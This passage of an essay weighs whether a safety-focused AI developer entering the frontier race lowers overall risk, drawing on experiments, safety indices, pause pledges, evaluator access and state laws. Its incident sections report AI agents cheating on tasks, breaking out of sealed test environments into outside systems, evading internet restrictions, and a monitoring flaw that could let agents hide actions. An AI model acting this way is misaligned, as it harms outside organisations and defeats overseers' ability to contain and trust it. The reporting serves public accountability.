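Formal models assume that companies respond to incentives in a particular way, and real people may not. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, mostly in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted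 at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending up with nothing.

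The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. In a 10% group added later, the figure was 64%. The researchers also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no clear effect.

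The result in the title came from a search through the data afterwards. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player with a 50% chance of switching to Unsafe would have about a 57% chance if they were one step further behind. The evidence is thin. In one version of the analysis, an effect this large would turn up by chance 4.8% of the time if falling behind made no difference, just under the usual limit of 5%. In a version that ignores each player's opening move, the figure is 11.3%. The effect also seems to disappear or reverse after rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. In the simplest versions of the analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

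The stronger result is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent played Safe would have about a 70% chance after the opponent played Unsafe. This result also came from the later search, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that it may not be causal, since each choice depends on the whole history of the game. If people do respond this way, the result supports both sides, because a reckless entrant would make its rivals more reckless, while one that visibly plays Safe might make them more cautious.

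Neither result is strong evidence about AI developers. The players risked a few pounds of their own money, whereas a catastrophe caused by a developer would mainly harm other people. Forty-four per cent of the players were South African, and presumably none of them ran an AI company. Most importantly, every race had exactly two players, so the experiment did not test what happens when a third enters.

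### The most optimistic founder

A company can also enter because its founders have misjudged the effect of entering. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people who care only about the common good could each do something that would affect everyone, and each acts on her own judgement, somebody will do it more often than is best. This is because it takes only one person who overestimates the benefits.

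Suppose that founding another frontier company would be mildly harmful, with a true value of −1. Five groups of would-be founders independently estimate this value, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each group goes ahead if its estimate is positive, which requires an error of more than +1 and has a probability of about 16%. The chance that all five stay out is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. The chance that at least one group founds a harmful company is therefore about 58%, compared with 16% if only one group were considering it.

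Nobody in this example is greedy or unusually foolish. If the prospect of wealth makes every estimate half a point too high, the chance that a given group goes ahead rises to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five does so rises to 84%. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

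The groups would do much better if they shared their estimates. They would found a harmful company about 3% of the time if they went ahead only when at least three of the five estimates were positive, and about 1% of the time if they went ahead only when the average estimate was positive. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases.

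*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, objects that sensible people would allow for the unilateralist's curse. A founder's decision matters only if nobody else would act, and in that case the others have probably seen something wrong with the idea. In one example, fifteen people whose impressions are right 75% of the time each consider whether to publish a risky paper. A rational person whose own impression is favourable would publish it only about 15% of the time. The post still finds that a majority vote makes far fewer mistakes than individuals deciding alone.

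For frontier AI, this advice means that would-be founders should take seriously the views of people who share their fears but have decided not to build. This is hard because the answer depends on whom they ask. Most people at MIRI would vote against another developer, while many of Anthropic's early investors would presumably have voted for one.

Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Many good ideas looked bad to most people at first. That is a better reason to let someone publish an unpopular theory than to let someone endanger everybody, because other people can reject a theory but cannot opt out of a catastrophe.

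Unlike the five groups in the example, real founders also make overlapping errors, because they read the same papers and some of them used to share an office. If all five groups always made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful entry would fall back to 16%, but comparing notes would no longer help.

### Four safer alternatives

The founders of at least four frontier companies said they wanted to build AI more safely than someone else. The first was OpenAI, whose founders were worried about Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. They announced it as a non-profit in December 2015 and said that not having to make money would let OpenAI focus on benefiting people.

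Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to do this, and they started their own company in 2021. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and then fallen out with it, registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for six months. When he presented the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He thought an AI that was curious about the universe would want to keep people around because they are interesting.

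Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with two partners. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so they would not have to rush products to market. But their founding statement promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Investors valued the company at about $32 billion by April 2025, although it had no product.

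These founders cannot all have been right that the world needed their company. Each of the later three was responding, at least partly, to a company that had started as the safe alternative. This is the pattern we would expect from the unilateralist's curse.

It does not prove the curse, though, because nobody keeps a list of the people who considered starting a careful AI company and decided against it. Some developers, such as Meta and Mistral, did not present themselves as a safer alternative, and would probably have entered the field anyway once language models began to make money. The four companies also differ, so someone could think that founding OpenAI was a mistake and that founding Anthropic was a reasonable response to it.

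OpenAI's history offers the best evidence that a safer alternative can speed up the company it was meant to restrain. Google had shown a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it to the public, partly because it might say false or offensive things. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers treated the release as an emergency, and by March 2023 the company was offering its own chatbot. Without ChatGPT, Google would surely have released one eventually, but it seems very unlikely to have done so that winter.

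### Whether Anthropic sped up the field

Anthropic's defenders can point out that another company released ChatGPT. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic says that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the field. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, after other companies' models had narrowed the gap.

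Anthropic may have sped up its rivals even while holding back its own model. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (*The Atlantic*, November 2023) that OpenAI's staff had heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's managers then told employees to get one ready within weeks, and the result was ChatGPT. If the report is right, a careful company's unreleased model helped prompt one of the industry's most important product launches. But OpenAI had other competitors to worry about, and it might have released ChatGPT a few months later anyway.

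The case against Anthropic is easier to make from 2024 onwards, when it stopped holding back. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which beat the scores OpenAI had first reported for GPT-4 on many standard tests, although a newer version of GPT-4 did better on most of them with carefully chosen prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, a program that writes and edits software on its own for long stretches. OpenAI and Google released similar tools within about four months. They had already been working on AI for programmers for years, but Anthropic showed them how much customers wanted it. Tools like these also help AI companies build their next models.

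Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, so the serious dispute is about how much Anthropic has accelerated it and whether the company does enough good to outweigh that. Karnofsky thinks the effect is slight, because investors and engineers would otherwise have gone to other companies. That is plausible for money but less convincing for ideas and for fear of a particular rival, which don't move elsewhere when a company closes.

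Gan's figures give a rough sense of how much risk a speed-up might add. If the risk at full speed is 75%, delaying every company by another month lowers it to about 73%. If the risk is 25%, the same delay lowers it to a little under 24%. An entrant that speeds everyone up by a month therefore adds roughly one or two percentage points. In the earlier break-even example, a company with a one in four chance of winning could add five points of risk and still break even. At a little over one point a month, it would reach that limit by speeding everyone up by about four months. Both sets of numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a speed-up too small for anyone to detect could determine whether the company's entry raises or lowers the overall risk.

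However, losing a month matters more at some stages than at others. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from, a company that brought today's models forward by a few months deprived those researchers of little useful time and let them start learning from better models sooner. Lost months would matter most just before AI becomes dangerous.

This defence has two weaknesses. Legislators, unlike safety researchers, could have used the earlier months, because they did not need a capable model to start drafting a law. The defence also gets weaker as the models improve. A company that believes Amodei's latest warnings can excuse having hurried in 2024 but not hurrying now, which is presumably one reason Anthropic has begun to delay its own training.

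### Whether it has to be a race

All this assumes that the developers are in a race. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, disputes that in her 2023 *Time* article *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. In a classic arms race, a country is safer if it builds more weapons than its enemy, but she argues that the first company to build superintelligence may be no safer, because it could lose control of it.

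Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully. But one person thinks that although the ice may break if she runs, she can run more carefully than Bob, who might be about to run.

The comparison fits the careful entrant fairly well. Her care helps the others only if her running stops Bob from running or makes him run more gently. If he sees her start and sprints after her, the ice has to hold two runners. Grace concludes that a selfish person may do best to go slowly, even if others don't. That depends on how much safer a slower pace is, how bad it is to come second and how the others respond.

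The usual reply is that rival developers don't think AI is dangerous. Someone like Andreessen, who calls the fear of AI a superstition, won't slow down just because a competitor does. This is a fair objection to relying on example alone. But rivals' opinions can change, and in a longer 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace complains that people who worry about AI have been too quick to give up on changing minds. Persuading rivals may be slow and uncertain, but so is outpacing them, and a failed attempt at persuasion doesn't add to the danger.

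Anthropic is trying to compete in the AI race while warning others about its dangers. Its critics think rival developers will not believe a warning from a company that is already racing. Its defenders think rivals listen only to companies as advanced as they are, and can point out that Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down within hours but had not done the same for critics outside the industry.

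## Whether promised restraint survives competition

A careful developer does good by competing only if it stays careful. The first safety frameworks date from 2023, so there is now evidence on whether the companies that accept limits are measurably safer than the others, and whether they keep those limits when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using US letter grades from A (4 points) to F (0). They graded against absolute standards, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The overall score averages their grades.

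| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
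| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Anthropic comes first, and the three companies with the best frameworks take the top three places. But this result is partly circular, because the experts gave marks for having a good framework. The scores for current harms are a better test, since they cover things like a model's results on safety tests, users' privacy and the company's response to incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher there than Meta and xAI, even though Meta and xAI have published frameworks and Z.ai and Alibaba have not.

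The index also rewards openness, which is not the same as safety. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and they fill the bottom four places. Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit the way it develops models, NDTV reported. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* sensibly treats the grades as a guide to how a company governs itself, not to how safely its products behave.

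Anthropic's bet depends most on existential safety, the area that covers plans and research for keeping control of very powerful AI. Anthropic and OpenAI share the top grade in this area, a D+, and the reviewers judged the whole industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". A defender can still say that it matters who builds such AI first, because a D+ is better than an F. But a careful entrant has much less to offer when its own safety work is also poor.

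### Testing the models

In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan began publishing the results of its own safety tests on many companies' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

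Differences that large are hard to dismiss as differences on paper, but they do not follow the frameworks very closely. Google DeepMind has a framework, and the gap between two of its models is larger than the gaps between most companies, because the newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated only 8% of the time. Google's models also did best on another test, which measured how easily an attacker can hijack a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Customers want agents that do the work they report having done, so OpenAI and Anthropic had a commercial reason to reduce cheating whether or not they had promised to be careful.

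Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. However, its co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model came first. That connection doesn't make the results wrong.

The contrast is sharper in what companies do before they release a model. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, the document describing the model mentioned no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* acknowledged that the company might have run tests and kept the results private, and said V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous. But V3.2 is an open model, so DeepSeek could not have recalled it if it had turned out to be dangerous.

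OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models for dangerous abilities and publish results. So developers with strict limits take more precautions than the least careful ones, and at least some of their models behave better. Nobody has shown how much this lowers the risk of a catastrophe, and the break-even condition depends on that amount.

### Break-ins during testing and training

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each entered outside computer systems during testing or training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then entered the systems of real organisations (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

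All four companies have safety frameworks, so having one isn't enough to keep a model contained. This may be partly because frameworks developed around the decision to release a model, whereas these models did harm without anyone releasing them to the public for that purpose. Days before the attack on Hugging Face, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it used models widely.

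The incidents do not show that frameworks are useless. That would require knowing how often similar incidents happen at companies without frameworks, and those companies may not detect or disclose them. Suppose one developer has five incidents and detects and reports four of them, while another has twenty and reports two. The first would look twice as dangerous despite having a quarter as many incidents. The leading companies also have the models most capable of breaking into computer systems, and nobody can count the break-ins that their precautions prevented.

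The incidents weaken one argument for a careful developer, that it can study dangerous models safely. If Anthropic can't reliably seal a test environment, its research exposes other people to some of the danger it is meant to reduce.

### When developers held back

OpenAI's restraint in 2026 mostly followed its failures. In August it reported a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the company stopped most work that involved letting its most capable models use tools.

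Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In mid-November OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which later cheated least in Gray Swan's test. The delay, though short, may therefore have improved safety somewhat.

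A company whose agents have just attacked another company has selfish reasons to pause, because another break-in could lead to lawsuits and new regulation and frighten customers. OpenAI's pauses show that it will give up some time under those conditions, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if only its own staff knew about the problem.

Anthropic has more often held back before any public failure. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that doubts about safety were one reason for releasing the first Claude about six months late. In February 2025, safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He postponed the launch even though rivals were rushing to release models and he was closing an investment that valued Anthropic at over $61 billion, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. After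 nearly a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared.

From February to June 2026, Anthropic withheld general release of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its models, which it feared might include autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

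The most deliberate of these sacrifices was Anthropic's decision to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company says it also moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security (La Nación). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes an essay in which Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it.

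Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock listing. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less newsworthy but more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is very weak evidence of what the six-week delay cost the company. Investors had been able to read about the delay for a month, and funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day.

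The 14-day wait is harder to assess because Anthropic may still use a new model for alignment, security and safety work during that time. Using the new model to find flaws in a training method may make the next model both safer and more capable. Anthropic decides whether such work counts as safety research, and it has not announced that anyone will check those decisions.

Restraint has delayed these companies by weeks and months. None of them has yet had to decide whether to stop when stopping would mean losing its place at the frontier for good, so we can't tell from their record what they would do. Their written policies are some evidence of what they expect to do.

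### The rewritten pause pledge

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept its promise to define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that it had published its later changes, and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the new policy left out. This was a fairly small retreat, but it shows how a company can drop a commitment without breaking the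 policy in force.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", but only while it judges that it has a significant lead. If its rivals catch up, it may continue without that argument, so a two-month lead commits it to at most two months of delay.

Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped alone, its least careful rivals would set the pace. This is the argument for having a safety-bound developer at the frontier, applied to that developer's own rules. Anthropic deserves some credit for honesty, because a promise it intends to keep is better than a stricter one it would abandon under pressure. But the rewrite gives up much of what made the company safety-bound, because its rivals now help determine how careful it has to be.

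The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and that some of the four companies had made restraint depend on what competitors do. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and remain more protective than that developer.

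Clauses like these can interact badly. Imagine four developers that each promise to stay a little more careful than the least careful of the others. One releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second relaxes its own rules to just above that level, and the remaining two can now cite two careless rivals to justify relaxing theirs. All four end up less careful without breaking a promise. Transformer made a similar point about DeepSeek, warning that a developer that skips safety tests strengthens the argument for American companies to cut corners.

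Anthropic has behaved better since February than its policy required. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new flagship models in November, so Anthropic probably did not have the kind of lead that would have obliged it to wait, but it waited anyway. This will reassure people who trust the company's leaders, but it should worry anyone who wanted the policy to bind whoever runs the company next.

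### How the evaluator pledge turned out

Whether embedded evaluators can tell the public if a company keeps its word depends on what they may see and publish.

Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to delivering the employee-like access that both promised. In October it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission. The company may ask METR to leave out a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds a model, but METR can disclose these omissions and say whether it thinks they were justified.

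These terms still leave much hidden. According to Tech Trenches, when METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic offers as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

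Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and agreed to fund the work directly. This was an odd choice because the two companies already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI tried a narrower arrangement before Altman made his pledge. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards. Two outsiders found these weaknesses in three weeks, which is a strong argument for letting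 more in. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary. The company could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose what was missing.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Unlike the summer's evaluators, Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

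In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that OpenAI's arrangement with its embedded evaluators is better than nothing but not what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read the staff's internal messages, they can talk only to certain people, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator could do excellent work on these terms and still be unable to tell whether the company had kept a promise.

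Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

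Because the companies fear that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a rival, they restrict the people who could find out whether competition is making a company less safe.

### What can hold a company to its word

Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations incorporated in Delaware. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Under Delaware law, this duty gives directors who sacrifice revenue for safety a defense if a shareholder sues them, but it does little to require that sacrifice. The law does not specify how to strike the balance, and it protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person could have made it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance.

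Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees can't order a pause. They would have to appoint directors willing to vote for one, or to replace a chief executive who refused to pause. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics complain that they can't see the company's agreements with its investors, which might limit the trust in other ways.

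OpenAI has a more direct safeguard. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, although it kept only about a quarter of the shares when the company reorganised in 2025. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. But nearly the same people sat on both boards after the reorganisation, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants them to give up.

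OpenAI's history suggests that a board's legal powers may matter less than the cooperation of those the company depends on. In November 2023, the charity's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power and offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. A board that tried to halt a profitable model might meet the same resistance, particularly from staff who own shares.

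Anthropic's stock listing on 19 November 2026 eased some of these pressures and added others. It raised $81 billion, the most raised in any initial public offering, so Anthropic can fund a delay more easily than a company that needs new investors within months. But Anthropic now has shareholders who see its share price every day and can compare its results with its rivals' every quarter. Its prospectus warned them that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told.

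The listing also makes it much easier to sue. Shareholders in an unlisted Delaware public benefit corporation must together own at least 2% of the shares to bring a case about how its directors balance profit and purpose. At Anthropic's valuation in early 2025, that was more than $1.2 billion worth. In a listed company, they need only 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, $2 million was fewer than 19,000 shares. The engineer in the earlier example, with her $5 million, could qualify on her own.

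Shareholders could bring such a suit because the company released a model too early or too late. Courts give directors so much latitude that either suit would probably fail. But the directors would have to explain their decision under oath, which might improve safety more than the verdict would.

### The case against trusting Anthropic

Critics see the rewritten pause pledge as part of a pattern that began when Anthropic started pushing the frontier after giving some early investors the impression that it would not. Some of the company's severance agreements also barred departing employees from criticising it, a practice it changed in 2024 after OpenAI was criticised for a similar one. Anthropic conceded that the clauses conflicted with its mission and said that people who had signed them were free to say that they had.

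Critics also say that Anthropic asks for regulation in public while weakening it in private. In October 2026, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. The draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Two days after the report, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the part about state law. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for stronger federal powers and for states to remain free to go further. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been reacting to the draft's exposure.

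Keeping a limit does little good if the limit allows too much, as Anthropic's military work shows. The company gave up the Pentagon contract to keep its limits. But when journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used its system. He added that the use did not break Anthropic's rules, because a person had made the final decision.

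Other critics think the talk of danger is dishonest. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulation that suited it. The technology journalist Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark meant what they said. He is probably right, since a company that only wanted to look safe would hardly have fought the Pentagon over safety. But sincere people can still persuade themselves to break a promise, and trusting their own motives may make that easier.

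Amodei says that Anthropic has made many mistakes but has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders often can't tell when circumstances forced its decisions.

Anthropic could make this easier to judge with little effort. METR's researchers already have access to many of its internal systems. If the company let them see its training schedule and publish the dates, people would know in January whether the six-week delay had happened as described, and whether anyone had used a new model too early.

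## Who has the authority to decide who builds

If METR confirms in January that Anthropic delayed its training exactly as announced, people will have more reason to trust the company, but they will still have had no say in whether it should train the model. Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has said Amodei should not be in charge of Anthropic if he really thinks the technology might wipe people out. Many people who disagree with Sacks about regulation would agree with him on this, but that agreement does not settle who should make the decision instead.

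### Being right and being in charge

A company can be correct about what would be best for everyone and still have no right to impose it. The philosopher David Estlund asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows that his neighbours drink too much may tell them so, but he may not take away their alcohol. Similarly, if a developer met the break-even condition, its entry would make everyone a little safer, but that would not entitle it to decide for eight billion people.

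Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason to worry even about a company that decides well. Pettit thinks a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master can stop being kind whenever he likes. Anthropic's pledge to pause gave the public some protection until February 2026, when the company rewrote it and nobody outside the company had the power to block the change.

Defenders can answer that people don't always need authority to act. A passer-by may direct traffic around a crash although nobody appointed her, but she must not delay the police and must make way when they arrive. If a developer is in her position, its right to decide is temporary, and it has a duty not to obstruct the laws that would replace its judgement. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which counts in its favour. But the company also promoted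 a weak federal bill in 2026.

A better claim to decide could come from democratic law, from accountability to the people at risk, or from an agreement between countries. Under democratic law, people who dislike the result at least had a vote and can try to change it at the next election. But the US Congress answers to about 4% of the world's people, and California's legislature to about 0.5%. If either allowed a company to build superintelligence, everyone else would face a danger they could not vote on.

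Robert Goodin argued in a 2007 paper that everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it. For frontier AI, that means everyone alive. Nobody can hold a vote that large, but there are weaker forms of accountability. People at risk could get honest information about the danger, challenge a decision before an independent judge and receive compensation for any harm. A company can publish the information by itself, but complaints against it need a judge from outside the company.

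A body created by treaty could represent far more people than Congress does, although some of the governments that signed the treaty would not answer to their own citizens. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argued in 2006 that, to be legitimate, a global institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic rights, and do better than the realistic alternatives.

Amodei doubts that anyone should have full control of AI. He thinks it will soon be too capable to entrust entirely to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on the power of both. He mentions the East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state.

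### Four legal tools

Rules differ in how much they restrict a newcomer with enough money to train a frontier model. A disclosure duty lets it build but requires it to tell the public or the government what it is doing. An audit requirement makes it let someone check that work. A licensing requirement, or an official power to block a model, can stop it altogether. Liability lets it go ahead but makes it pay for any harm it causes.

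Most of the law that now applies to frontier developers in Europe and the United States relies on disclosure. The thresholds below are numbers of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Applies from | Largest penalty | Can it stop a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It can keep a model off the EU market |
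| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No |
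| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state recognition | State criteria due by January 2028 | None for developers | No |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | September 2026 | None | No |

### Disclosure

California was the first American state to pass a law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A developer with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

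SB 53 makes some of a company's promises legally binding, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. But the company still writes the framework, and to drop a pledge to pause, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. An unsupervised cyberattack counts as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified only under the heading for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

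New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the largest fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

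These fines are tiny for the companies that would pay them. Anthropic raised about 27,000 times the larger fine in its stock listing, and the engineer with $5 million in shares could pay that fine herself. A company could be fined for several violations, and it might care more about the publicity than the money. But the fine would not deter a developer that expected to gain a month on its rivals by hiding something.

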